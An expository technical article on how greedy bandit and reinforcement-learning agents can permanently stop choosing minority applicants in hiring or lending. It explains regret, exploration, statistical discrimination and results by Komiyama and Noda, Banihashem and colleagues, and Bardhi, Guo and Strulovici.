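# Under-exploration of minority groups by bandit and reinforcement-learning agents

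## How agents learn from the outcomes of their own choices

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well an applicant works only after hiring that person. Software that makes such decisions and learns from the results likewise has outcome data only for the people it accepted. If a group of applicants is small, or if the first few members accepted do badly, a system designed to collect as much reward as possible may stop accepting the group. It then gets no new data that could correct an estimate that was too low. The system can go on treating the group worse indefinitely without being designed to, even when the group's members are as good as other applicants.

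### Bandit problems and reinforcement learning

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the outcome of the one it picked. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out differently. The basic version has K options and T rounds. In each round, the learner picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that option's fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not know at the start. In the simplest application to people, the options are groups of applicants and a round is one hire or one loan.

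The restriction on feedback is what makes the problem hard. Slivkins contrasts it with an investor who buys one stock each morning and by evening can look up how every other stock did. The investor can discover that a neglected stock was a good buy without ever buying it. A lender has no such price list for the people it turned down. (Data that record outcomes only for accepted people go by the name selective labels.)

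In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees features of each option or person before choosing. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor who reads a patient's history and then picks a treatment. Since no single treatment suits everybody, they compare the learner with the best policy, where a policy is a rule for turning features into choices.

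Hiring fits this description well. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire one worker from a set of candidates. Each firm sees every candidate's group and characteristics, along with the record of all past hires, and predicts skill as a weighted sum of the characteristics. The weights differ between groups because the same exam score or recommendation letter can mean different things for people from different backgrounds. As a result, firms learn nothing about the weights for minority workers from hiring majority workers, no matter how many they hire.

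In reinforcement learning, choices also change later situations. Foster and Rakhlin describe an episode of H steps. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends on the current state and the action. A contextual bandit is the special case with H = 1. A lender's refusals may leave people without a credit history, so that they return next year with weaker applications. The lender's problem is one of reinforcement learning if we include this effect, and a contextual bandit problem if we take each year's applicants as given.

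### Greedy choice, exploration and regret

A greedy learner always picks the option with the highest current estimate, which in the basic problem is the average of the rewards it has received from that option. This rule would be sensible if the learner saw every outcome, but it sees only the outcomes of the options it picks. A two-option example from Foster and Rakhlin, restated here in terms of hiring, shows how the rule can fail. Suppose every worker from group A produces 0.5, while a worker from group B produces 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so group B is better on average, at 0.75. The employer hires once from each group and is greedy from then on.

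With probability 1/4 the first group B worker produces nothing. The estimate for B is then 0, the estimate for A is 0.5, and the employer hires from A in every later round. Only hires from B could correct the mistake, and the employer no longer makes any. The same happens if the first worker from B succeeds and the next two fail, because the average for B drops to 1/3, below the estimate for A. If the employer settles ties in favour of B, the overall chance that it abandons the better group for good is one in three. This state, in which the learner no longer chooses a group and so never corrects a low estimate of it, is called lock-in.

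Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback, not to decisions being made one after another. If the employer could see in each round what a worker from B would have produced, B's average would climb towards 0.75 and the greedy rule would switch back.

Regret measures the damage. It is the reward lost, summed over all rounds, compared with always making the best choice. Slivkins writes it as

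R(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ\* is the mean reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the option chosen in round t. Suppose the employer above hires from A, then from B, then from A again. The best possible total is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The employer's choices are worth 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75, so regret after three rounds is 0.5. The formula uses mean rewards, so luck drops out. Hiring from B in the second round costs no regret at all, even if that worker produced nothing, because it was the right choice. The cost comes from the reaction to it.

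If the employer then stays with A, each further round adds 0.25, and after 1,000 rounds regret is about 250. This regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the employer never corrects the error. Sublinear regret may also keep growing, but more and more slowly, so the average loss per round goes to zero. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) states that the greedy rule generally has linear regret because, as in this example, the learner can underestimate the best option after a single try and never pick it again.

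The simplest fix is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn from its outcome. A learner that follows the epsilon-greedy rule makes the greedy choice most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an option at random. With two groups and ε = 0.1, an employer locked in to group A would still hire from B in about 5% of rounds, or about 50 times in 1,000, which is usually more than enough to learn that B is better. But the random choices continue after the employer switches to B, so it still hires from A in 5% of rounds and loses about 12.5 per 1,000 rounds. With a fixed ε, regret therefore still grows linearly, but much more slowly.

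An agent can limit its losses by exploring less as data accumulate. Slivkins shows that if the exploration probability ε shrinks in proportion to t to the power −1/3, where t is the number of rounds, regret grows roughly as t to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, the average loss per round is 0.1 over the first 1,000 rounds and 0.01 over the first million. An agent can instead do all its exploring at the start, as in a pilot scheme that accepts a fixed number of people from each group before using any estimates to choose. This gives a similar guarantee on regret, although Slivkins calls its performance during the trial phase "terrible". Both methods spend as many trials on poor options as on promising ones. Upper confidence bound methods direct trials better by adding a larger bonus to an option's estimate when less is known about it. Their regret grows roughly as the square root of the number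 of rounds.

Random exploration is much less effective in reinforcement learning. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of H steps with two actions at each. One action leads to the next step, the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. A learner choosing at random reaches the reward with probability 1/2^H, which is about one in a million for 20 steps. By analogy, if members of some group do their best work only after an employer has hired, trained and promoted them, an employer that experiments by making each of these decisions at random will rarely see that work.

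*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) cites proofs that the greedy rule comes close to the best achievable regret in some contextual problems. The usual explanation is that applicants vary, so even when the learner underrates a group, an exceptional member may still look like the best candidate. Hiring that person produces data on the group. Researchers disagree about how far this effect can be relied on, and this is one of the main disputes in the subject.

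Regret also measures only the learner's losses, so it can be low even when a group is treated unfairly. In a plain bandit problem with two equally good groups, a learner that always picks the same group has zero regret, although the other group gets nothing. Regret and fairness are linked in the hiring model of Komiyama and Noda, because candidates differ as individuals and an employer that ignores a group will sometimes miss the best candidate. They find that when the groups are identical at the outset, lasting underestimation of one group implies linear regret, and vice versa.

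### Small groups and disfavoured groups

A learner can have too little data about a group because the group is small or because the group's early results looked bad. These two causes often occur together and are easy to confuse.

A minority group has few members among the people the agent can choose from, so even a learner that picks at random will have less data about it. Suppose a lender grants 100 loans in proportion to the applicants, 90 to a majority and 10 to a minority, and 80% of borrowers in each group repay. The standard error (the typical error) in the estimated repayment rate is about 4 percentage points for the majority and 13 for the minority. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so a group with one-ninth as much data has an error three times as large.

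Errors of this kind are as likely to make a small group look too good as too bad. A lender that overrates the group makes more loans to it, sees how they turn out and lowers its estimate, but a lender that underrates the group makes fewer loans and may never see the evidence that would correct the error. The learner therefore tends to correct overestimates and keep underestimates, and groups with noisier estimates are more exposed to this. Komiyama and Noda call the outcome perpetual underestimation and base their account of minority workers on it.

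A group of any size is disfavoured if the agent's early estimate of it is lower than its estimate of another group. Women might make up half of a firm's applicants and still be disfavoured if the first few women it hired did badly, or if it started out with a low opinion of them. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici with only two workers, one from each group, so group size plays no part. The firm starts with the worker who seems very slightly more promising. In a job where only failures attract notice, such as night watch, the firm keeps that worker until something goes wrong, and the other may never get a chance.

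If a learner keeps choosing a small group, it will slowly gather more data about that group, but waiting will not produce data about a group it has stopped choosing, however large that group is. Poor performance for a minority therefore does not by itself show lock-in, since the cause may be only a small sample that is still growing.

### Statistical discrimination and animus

Economists have long separated two explanations of why an employer might treat equally good workers differently. In 1957, Gary Becker attributed the difference to animus, arguing that some employers dislike hiring Black workers and will give up profit to avoid it. The other explanation is statistical discrimination, in which employers treat workers unequally because of beliefs about their group's average. Borjas and Goldberg, in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, describe it as a "rational reaction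 to uncertainty".

The statistical approach began with two papers. Phelps (1972) considered an employer who sees only an imperfect test score and so predicts a worker's productivity as a weighted average of that score and the average of the worker's group. The less reliable the test, the more weight the employer puts on the group average. Arrow (1973) argued that employers' beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling, because workers who expect employers to doubt their group's skills have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the doubt correct.

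Both theories assume that the employer's beliefs about the group are correct. Lepage (2020) points out that these canonical models therefore explain lasting discrimination as a response to real differences in productivity. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of empirical economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 considered inaccurate beliefs. According to Komiyama and Noda, theorists who did allow for mistaken beliefs mostly attributed them to psychological bias or limited reasoning.

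The bandit approach can explain false beliefs about a group without assuming a real difference between groups or a psychological bias. Komiyama and Noda assume groups that are identical at the outset and firms that want only the most productive worker, and a false belief still arises and lasts. They attribute this to "endogenous data imbalance and insufficiency", meaning that the hiring decisions themselves produce the shortage of data. Phelps's formula takes the group average as given, but here the employer has to estimate it from workers it chose using its own earlier estimates. A run of hires from the neglected group could therefore overturn a false belief, though more data would not change a correct one.

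Each firm in Komiyama and Noda's model hires once and cares only about that hire. A firm that took a chance on a minority worker would carry the risk alone, and later firms would get most of the benefit of what it learned. Greedy choice is therefore rational for each firm but wasteful for all of them together. Competition might drive out prejudiced employers, because unprejudiced ones would hire the workers whom others reject and earn more, which is the classic objection to Becker that Arrow later pressed. Competition is less effective here because a rival can exploit a mistake only if it knows about it, and every firm in the model works from the same incomplete record.

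### Four kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs establish what must happen, or how often it happens, when a learner and its environment satisfy stated assumptions. They can show that lock-in can occur without prejudice and that a given remedy prevents it, but not that any particular bank or employer meets the assumptions.

Researchers also test new decision rules on records of real applicants. They run a rule over old hiring or lending files and compare its choices with the ones people actually made. The files usually hold no outcomes for rejected applicants, who are often the people an exploring rule would have picked. The same lack of outcomes causes under-exploration in the first place.

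In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the true quality of each group, and so knows when a belief is false and can trace it to the choices that produced it. This makes experiments the best test of cause and effect, for both people and software. However, behaviour in a short task with small stakes may not carry over to decisions in a personnel department.

Onuchic cites a study by Benson and Lepage that used the administrative records of a large American retailer, whose managers appeared to form biased beliefs from their own experience with earlier hires. Records like these can show that a pattern occurs where real jobs are at stake, but they are much less useful for ruling out animus or a real difference between groups, because nobody observes how the workers a manager never hired would have done.

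## Proofs that a reward-maximizing learner can stop choosing a group for good

### A worked example

Suppose an employer knows from long experience that workers from group A succeed half the time. Workers from group B succeed 60% of the time, but the employer does not know this because it has never hired one. It tries B and then acts greedily, hiring from B as long as B's observed success rate is at least 50%. Once B's failures outnumber its successes, the employer permanently switches to A.

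To find the chance of this, keep a score of B's successes minus B's failures. The score starts at 0, goes up by one with probability 0.6 and down by one with probability 0.4, and the employer quits when it reaches −1. Let r be the chance that the score ever drops one below its present level. With probability 0.4 the next worker fails and the drop happens at once. With probability 0.6 the next worker succeeds, and the score then has to drop by one twice, which has probability r × r. So

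r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The score rises by 0.2 per hire on average, so it may never fall low enough for the employer to stop hiring from the group, which rules out r = 1. The employer therefore abandons the better group for good with probability 2/3. In 60% of those cases, it does so after a single hire.

The same ratio gives the one-in-three chance in the earlier example, where B's success rate was 75% (0.25/0.75). Lock-in becomes more likely as the two groups get closer in quality. If B's workers succeed exactly half the time, the ratio is 1, and the employer is certain to drop B eventually, though doing so adds no regret.

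Trial hires reduce the risk of lock-in. Suppose the employer must hire ten workers from B before it may act on the results. About 17% of the time, failures outnumber successes at the end of the trial and the employer immediately stops hiring from B. If the score is instead s ≥ 0, the chance that it later falls to −1 is (2/3)^(s + 1). Averaging over all possible scores adds another 24 percentage points, so the total chance of lock-in is about 41%. It falls to about 12% with 50 trial hires and about 3.5% with 100.

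A small group usually gets fewer trials. If an employer makes 100 trial hires in proportion to applicants, a group with half the applicants gets 50 and a group with a tenth gets 10. If the two groups are of equal quality, the risk of lock-in is 12% for the larger group and 41% for the smaller one. The smaller group's risk is higher because each failure has more effect on a short record, even though its workers are no more likely to fail.

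### Patient employers

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that foresight does not remove the employer's problem. Rothschild's seller chooses between prices without knowing how customers will respond to each. It experiments as much as is worthwhile, given that it values later profit less than present profit. Even so, it may never learn the true state of demand, and it may settle on the worse price. Economists call this incomplete learning. Easley and Kiefer (1988) and Aghion and colleagues (1991) extended the analysis to much more general sets of choices.

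The hiring example shows why. Suppose the employer starts out thinking that B's success rate is either 60% or 40%, with even odds, and values each hire 5% less than the one before. All future hires together are then worth 19 times the present one. The odds that B is the better group fall by a third for each failure in excess of its successes. When B has eight more failures than successes, the probability that it is better is about 3.8%. Hiring from B once more would lower today's expected output by about 0.09. Even if that hire revealed B's true success rate, the expected gain would be only 0.038 × 0.1 × 19, or about 0.07. The employer therefore stops hiring from B by this point.

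A group that truly succeeds 60% of the time will at some point have eight more failures than successes with probability (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%. So even the best possible policy for this employer locks out the better group at least 3.9% of the time, though that is far less than 67%. More careful calculation would not lower this minimum, but it would fall if the employer cared more about the future or someone else paid for the trials.

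### General results on greedy choice

Researchers long assumed that greedy choice fails in most bandit problems, but they had proofs only for special cases. The simplest argument relies on every early trial of the better option going badly. With ten trial hires from B, that happens about once in 10,000 times, far below the actual 41% risk that greedy choice fails.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a much stronger result. In its model, customers choose one after another between two products, each relying on all earlier reviews and none experimenting for the benefit of others. The same mathematics applies to employers choosing between two groups. Each option starts with N₀ samples. If the gap in quality is small compared with 1/√N₀, the chance that nobody ever picks the better option again is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. In this range, halving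 the guaranteed minimum risk takes four times as many samples. For wider gaps, this minimum shrinks exponentially in N₀ times the gap squared. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it gives no figure for a particular employer.

The proof combines two unlucky events, neither of which requires an extremely unlikely run of failures. The better option's initial average must be somewhat too low, and the worse option's average must never fall below a threshold slightly higher than that. People keep choosing the worse option, so its average settles near its true value, and the proof shows that it has a reasonable chance of staying above the threshold over an unlimited number of rounds. The two events concern different options and are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

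Banihashem and colleagues' result also covers people who are not exactly greedy but value each option somewhere within a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The confidence level must not depend on the number of rounds, though the interval itself narrows as data accumulate. Moderate optimism about a little-known group lowers the guaranteed minimum risk of failure but does not remove it. Regret reaches the best achievable rate only if the confidence level rises with the number of rounds, which widens the interval for any given amount of data. A pessimistic employer, which marks down groups it knows little about, faces at least the same guaranteed minimum risk as a greedy one. If a fixed fraction of decision-makers are optimistic enough, the others can correct their estimates from the results without exploring themselves.

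Another theorem by Banihashem and colleagues concerns employers whose initial beliefs are right on average. Suppose an employer expects workers from A to succeed 60% of the time and workers from B 50%, and these are the correct averages over all the situations it might be in. Then the chance that it never hires a worker from B is at least 10%, the difference between the two expectations. The employer's estimate of A's advantage starts at 0.1, and although new evidence moves the estimate up or down, its expected value stays at 0.1. The employer hires from B only once the estimate has fallen to zero or below. Cases where this happens add nothing positive to the expected value, so the cases where it never happens must contribute at least 0.1. Since the estimate can never exceed 1, those cases must have a probability of at least 10%.

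This holds even if the employer draws conclusions about B from A's results. If the employer's beliefs leave every combination of success rates possible, B will be the better group in some of these cases, though not necessarily all, and expected regret grows linearly.

### Komiyama and Noda's hiring market

These results treat each group as a single option with a fixed success rate. In the hiring model of Komiyama and Noda, candidates also differ as individuals. The skill of worker i from group g is

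yᵢ = xᵢ · θ_g + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the list of the worker's observable characteristics, θ_g is the list of weights for group g, and εᵢ is a normally distributed error that nobody can predict. In each of N rounds, K₁ majority candidates and K₂ minority candidates apply to a new firm, which hires one person.

Firms estimate the weights separately for each group, from the shared record of past hires. They use ridge regression, a version of ordinary least squares that pulls estimates slightly towards zero in order to stabilize them when data are scarce. With a single characteristic the formula is

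estimate of θ_g = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

where the sums run over past hires from group g and λ is a small positive constant. A firm multiplies each candidate's characteristic by the estimated weight for that candidate's group and hires whoever has the highest predicted skill. Before this begins, a fixed number of firms must hire from groups chosen in advance, which gives each group some initial data. A group is perpetually underestimated if no firm hires any of its members after that initial phase.

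The pull towards zero slightly disadvantages a group with little data. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, with λ = 1 and two initial minority hires, it typically lowers the minority weight by about 4%. Most of the risk comes from chance errors in the data.

Their main negative theorem assumes identical groups, one normally distributed characteristic, and one minority candidate per round. Let N be the total number of hires. If more than log₂N majority candidates apply per round, then, up to logarithmic factors, the probability of perpetual underestimation does not vanish as N grows and expected regret is linear. With one candidate from each group per round, regret is sublinear. Ten majority candidates are enough for 1,000 hires, since log₂N is 9.97, and 20 are enough for a million.

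The proof starts with unlucky initial hires that make the estimated minority weight close to zero. Unless a minority candidate then has an extremely high score, the firm predicts less than half the true average skill for that candidate. The proof also needs the estimated majority weight to stay above half its true value in every round, which happens with probability at least 1/4 if there are enough initial majority hires. A majority candidate with an above-average score then always looks better than the minority candidate. All K₁ majority candidates score below average with probability (1/2)^K₁ in any one round, so the probability that this happens at least once in N rounds is at most N × (1/2)^K₁. This bound is less than 1 when K₁ is greater than log₂N, which is where the condition comes from.

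The guarantee is weak at the threshold. With N = 1,000 and ten majority candidates, the last part of the argument contributes a factor of 1 − 1,000/1,024, or about 2%. With 11 candidates the factor is 51%, and with 14 it is 94%. The estimated minority weight must be closer to zero when there are more rounds, so the guaranteed probability roughly halves between a thousand hires and a million. This probability also shrinks exponentially with the number of initial minority hires. The theorem therefore shows that the danger exists, but not that it is large.

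"Perpetual" in the theorem means for N rounds. With a pool of fixed size, there is always a small chance that every majority candidate looks bad in the same round, so a minority worker would eventually get a job, and longer periods therefore require larger pools. The wait can still be enormous. In the simulations, the characteristic has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so a single candidate scores below zero about 7% of the time, and ten candidates all score below zero about twice in a trillion rounds. If firms value the minority characteristic at roughly nothing, a minority candidate has to wait for approximately that event.

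Komiyama and Noda simulated 1,000 rounds of hiring 4,000 times, with two minority candidates and 2, 10, 30 or 100 majority candidates per round. Perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more frequent as their number rose. In a separate comparison with ten majority and two minority candidates, it took about 50 initial hires, about eight of them minority workers, to bring the problem under control.

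When firms stop hiring minority candidates, employers lose much less than the minority does. With ten majority candidates and one minority candidate of equal average quality in each round, the minority candidate is the best person for the job in about 91 rounds out of 1,000. Minority workers lose all of those jobs, while the firm loses only the difference between the best candidate and the one it hires. Linear regret could therefore look like a minor inefficiency in a company's accounts.

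### Separate models and pooled data

Firms in this model fit separate weights to groups that are in fact identical. Komiyama and Noda call the assumption of identical groups "unrealistic" but adopt it to ensure that any difference in hiring comes from learning. The firms do not know that the groups are alike, and a careful firm would want to allow for differences. Komiyama and Noda cite research finding that recommendation letters for female medical faculty differ systematically from those for men, and that lower-caste students in India tend to receive unfairly low exam scores.

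Under the theorem's assumptions, however, lock-in happens only because firms estimate separate weights for each group. If they pooled their data and estimated one set of weights, they would predict the same skill for any two candidates with the same characteristics. Each of 11 candidates would have an equal chance of getting the job from the first round, and every hire would improve the predictions for both groups.

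Pooling can make predictions less accurate when the groups differ. Suppose letters understate the ability of minority workers, so that one point on a letter score corresponds to 1.2 units of skill for them and 1 unit for everyone else. A pooled model trained almost entirely on majority workers will estimate that a point corresponds to about 1 unit for everyone. It will predict a skill of about 3 for a minority worker with a score of 3, when the true figure is 3.6. Hiring more majority workers only makes the firm more confident in the wrong estimate. The firm could discover the error by comparing predictions with results for its minority hires, but only if it had enough of them.

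A compromise is to start each group at the pooled estimate and let the group's own data gradually move it. Whether this shared information prevents lock-in depends on which possibilities it rules out. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, when the learner knows some relationship between the options and considers a finite number of possibilities, greedy choice fails if and only if there is a "decoy", meaning a possible but false state of affairs in which an inferior option is the best one and performs exactly as it does in reality. In the worked example, a world where B succeeds 40% of the time is a decoy. A succeeds half the time both there and in reality, so an employer that hires only from A can never tell the two apart.

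If the employer knew that the two success rates added up to 110%, there would be no decoy. Learning that A's rate is 50% would reveal that B's is 60%, and greedy choice would succeed. Slivkins and colleagues proved that greedy choice has sublinear regret, whatever data it starts with, if and only if no decoy exists. If one exists, the learner gets stuck on it with positive, though possibly very small, probability. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes failure with positive probability as the typical case for bandit problems with a fixed set of options. When the learner also sees features of each person, greedy choice succeeds in linear problems if those features are diverse enough, and can fail if they vary in too few ways.

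The compromise estimate therefore reduces the risk without eliminating it. When the groups are similar, the estimate for B starts close to the truth, so it takes more bad luck to push it far too low. But unless the employer is sure how B's quality relates to A's, the employer can know everything about A and still wrongly believe that B is worse.

### Policy-gradient learners

Many reinforcement-learning agents use policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of ranking actions by estimated value. In the standard version for bandit problems, each action has a score, and the agent converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Under the update rule in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), the agent subtracts a reference level, called a baseline, from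 each reward. If the result is positive, the agent raises the score of the action it took and lowers the others, and if the result is negative, it does the opposite.

Averaging the rule over the agent's possible choices gives the expected change in the score of action B:

η × π_B × (r_B − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, π_B is the probability of choosing B, r_B is B's average reward and r̄ is the average reward under the agent's current behaviour. The baseline cancels out. The factor π_B means that the agent learns slowly about an action it rarely takes, however good that action is.

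In the worked example, workers from A succeed 50% of the time and workers from B 60%. When the agent chooses each group half the time, the expected change in B's score is 0.025η. When it chooses B only 1% of the time, B's advantage over the agent's average is nearly twice as large, but the expected change is only about 0.001η, or 25 times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring random variation, B's share takes about 5,400 rounds to rise from 1% to half, and about 51,000 rounds if it starts at 0.1%. An early run of successes by workers from A could therefore put B at a disadvantage for most of the time a system is in use.

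Yet the standard softmax method does not lock in permanently. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with any constant learning rate, the agent's behaviour converges to the best action with probability 1. The method's committal rate helps to explain why. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) uses this rate to describe how quickly an agent would give up on other actions if it happened to take the same one every time. For softmax the rate is 1, so the chance of trying something else after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

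Some faster methods do lock in. Natural policy gradient rescales the updates so that learning slows down less when an action becomes rare, but this can also shrink the chance of trying other actions so quickly that its sum over all future rounds is finite. The same paper proves that, with positive probability, the agent can then choose an inferior action so many times in a row that it never samples the others again. This permanent lock-in happens even though the agent chooses at random and never sets any probability exactly to zero.

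Whether an agent stops choosing a group for good can depend on the baseline. With a low baseline, almost any result counts as good, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour and shows that natural policy gradient can settle on an inferior action even with the baseline that minimizes random variation in the updates, while some higher baselines guarantee that it reaches the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that using the agent's current expected reward as the baseline can also ensure this. If an agent hires almost entirely from A, that baseline is close to A's average reward, so ordinary results from A no longer push the agent further towards A.

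Convergence may still be slow. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) reports a 2025 result that, in any problem with two actions, regret grows only logarithmically if the learning rate is small enough compared with the reward gap between them. A gap of 0.01 requires a learning rate about ten times smaller than a gap of 0.1 does, and the guaranteed limit on regret is ten times higher. An employer does not know the gap in advance, so it cannot tell which learning rate is safe. The convergence proof for arbitrary learning rates also requires a single best action, so it does not cover a group that is exactly as good as the one the agent already prefers.

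## Models of when the disadvantage grows and when it corrects itself

Whether an early disadvantage lasts depends on details that the simplest bandit problem leaves out. Researchers have studied how much candidates differ from one another, whether work mainly reveals successes or failures, and how quickly an employer's knowledge of a group goes out of date.

### Variety among candidates

An employer that underrates a group may still hire from it when the other candidates are weak, and each such hire adds data that can correct the estimate. These hires become rarer as the number of rival candidates grows. In Komiyama and Noda's simulated hiring market, firms that value minority candidates at roughly zero hire one only when every majority candidate in the round scores below zero. That takes about 15 rounds on average with one majority candidate per round, 220 with two and 750,000 with five.

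Komiyama and Noda prove that when each round has one candidate from each group, expected regret is at most proportional to √N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of hires. They assume identical groups and normally distributed characteristics, but they need no minimum number of initial hires. The bound grows with √N because the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n rounds, and the sum of 1/√n over N rounds is about 2√N.

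The constant C is larger when candidates vary less, which makes the theorem's limit on regret weaker. C is inversely proportional to the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the mean of the characteristics divided by their standard deviation. In the simulated market that ratio is 1.5 and the chance is 6.7%. If the standard deviation were half as large, the ratio would be 3, the chance would be 0.13%, and the limit on regret would be about 50 times higher.

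In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose every candidate's features to make the learner fail, rather than drawing them from a fixed distribution. They then add a little normally distributed noise to each feature. If the learner uses one formula for everybody, greedy choice needs no initial data. Its regret over T rounds is then bounded by roughly √T/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so halving σ quadruples the bound.

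Kannan and colleagues show that when a firm fits separate weights for each group, greedy choice needs a "warm start", meaning some initial observations of every option. The number required does not depend on T, but it rises as the noise shrinks. With too few observations, regret is linear with constant probability in some cases.

Their proof also shows why a small group benefits less. Once the greedy learner's estimates are reasonably accurate, it regularly chooses an option in the rounds where that option is best. The proof guarantees nothing about options that are rarely best, and a learner loses little total reward by misjudging them. But if members of a small group are the best candidates in only a few rounds, the firm's data about them will grow slowly even if the learner regularly chooses them in those rounds.

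*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) proves that, with a single shared formula, the regret of greedy choice grows at most as T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is a better rate than √T. Ignoring constants, it gives a regret of 100 over a million rounds instead of 1,000. The result assumes that features come from a fixed distribution with added noise, that the learner updates in batches, and that regret is averaged over a known range of possible formulas. Under these conditions, greedy choice does almost as well as any algorithm could, because noisy data from one set of choices can substitute, though less efficiently, for the data that other choices would have produced. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves sublinear regret for greedy choice when the formula also has some known structure.

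Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that sees one person at a time and picks one of two options, such as two treatments, each with its own formula. Their condition is called covariate diversity. If X is the list of a person's features, then for every possible list of weights u,

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

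The indicator 1{X·u ≥ 0} keeps only the people on one side of a straight-line split, and λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue, measures how much those people vary in the direction where they vary least. The greedy learner's current estimates define one such split. Each option therefore gets at least a fixed share of people, however wrong the estimates are, and those people differ enough for the learner to learn the formula. Regret grows only logarithmically if, in addition, few people are close to the point where the two options are equally good. The guarantee does not extend to three or more options, where greedy choice succeeds only with some probability.

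Bastani and colleagues point out that their condition fails if the formulas contain a constant term, which in hiring would be a group's base level of skill. It fails because a constant term is equivalent to a feature that equals 1 for everybody, and a split that puts a weight of −1 on that feature and 0 on the rest leaves one side empty.

For example, suppose skill equals a constant of 10 plus a test score between 0 and 4 in both groups, and a few bad hires lead the employer to estimate the constant for group B as 5. The best candidate from B then appears to have a skill of 9, below the 10 estimated for the worst candidate from A. The employer never hires from B again, no matter how much the scores vary. The noise assumption of Kannan and colleagues excludes this case too, since a constant has no noise. That exclusion is a serious limitation because ordinary regression models nearly always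 include a constant.

These conditions are hard for a small group to meet. Its members usually compete with several majority candidates for each opening, and Komiyama and Noda proved that regret can be linear in that situation. The group also tends to have the least initial data, so it is the most likely to lack a warm start.

Greedy choice often does well in practice, though. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. But those totals do not show how small groups fared.

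### Jobs that reveal successes and jobs that reveal failures

In the models above, the employer keeps making a mistake because it lacks data. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) shows that a large disadvantage can arise even if the employer has accurate beliefs and plans ahead perfectly. In the paper's two-worker model, the employer starts with worker A, who seems very slightly more likely to be good than worker B.

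The first example is a job where only failures attract notice. A good worker never fails, and a bad one fails on average once a year. Worker A has a 50% chance of being good, and worker B has a 49.9% chance. If A does not fail, the employer's estimate that A is good rises to 73% after one year and 95% after three, while its estimate for B stays at 49.9%.

As the initial difference between the workers shrinks to nothing, B's expected lifetime earnings as a fraction of A's approach

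(1 − p) × λ/(λ + r)

where p is the chance that A is good, λ is the rate at which a bad worker fails, and r is the rate at which the workers discount future pay. The first factor is the chance that A is bad, so that B eventually gets a turn, and the second is the cost of waiting for it. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the ratio is 0.5 × 1/1.1, or about 45%. Even if failures came to light instantly, it would rise only to 50%. The ratio is lower when both workers are more likely to be good. If p is 90%, B can expect only 9% of A's earnings, because A will probably never fail.

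The result is different if only successes attract notice, as in some kinds of sales or research. Say that a good worker has a major success once a year on average and a bad one never does. Each day without a success now makes A look slightly worse. A's estimated chance of being good falls to B's level after

t\* = (1/λ) × ln[ p_A(1 − p_B) / ((1 − p_A)p_B) ]

where λ is now the rate of successes. With chances of 50% and 49.9%, this takes about a day and a half, and the probability that A succeeds in that time is 0.2%. From then on the employer divides the work equally until one of them has a success. That worker then keeps the job for good, so the two have almost equal prospects at the start but may end up with very different careers.

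Many jobs reveal both successes and failures. Bardhi and colleagues show that the outcome for nearly identical workers depends on which of the two arrives faster, and that the disadvantage persists if the rates are equal. When the workers differ noticeably at the start, the outcome shifts gradually from one case to the other. If A has a 50% chance of being good and the other worker has a 40% chance, A's head start lasts about five months when only successes are visible. If good workers succeed 1.05 times a year and bad ones fail 0.95 times a year, it lasts about four years unless a success or failure ends it sooner.

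In a job that reveals failures, B suffers the same large loss even if the workers are equally good and the employer wrongly rates B slightly lower. A small random error in an early estimate could therefore cause this loss.

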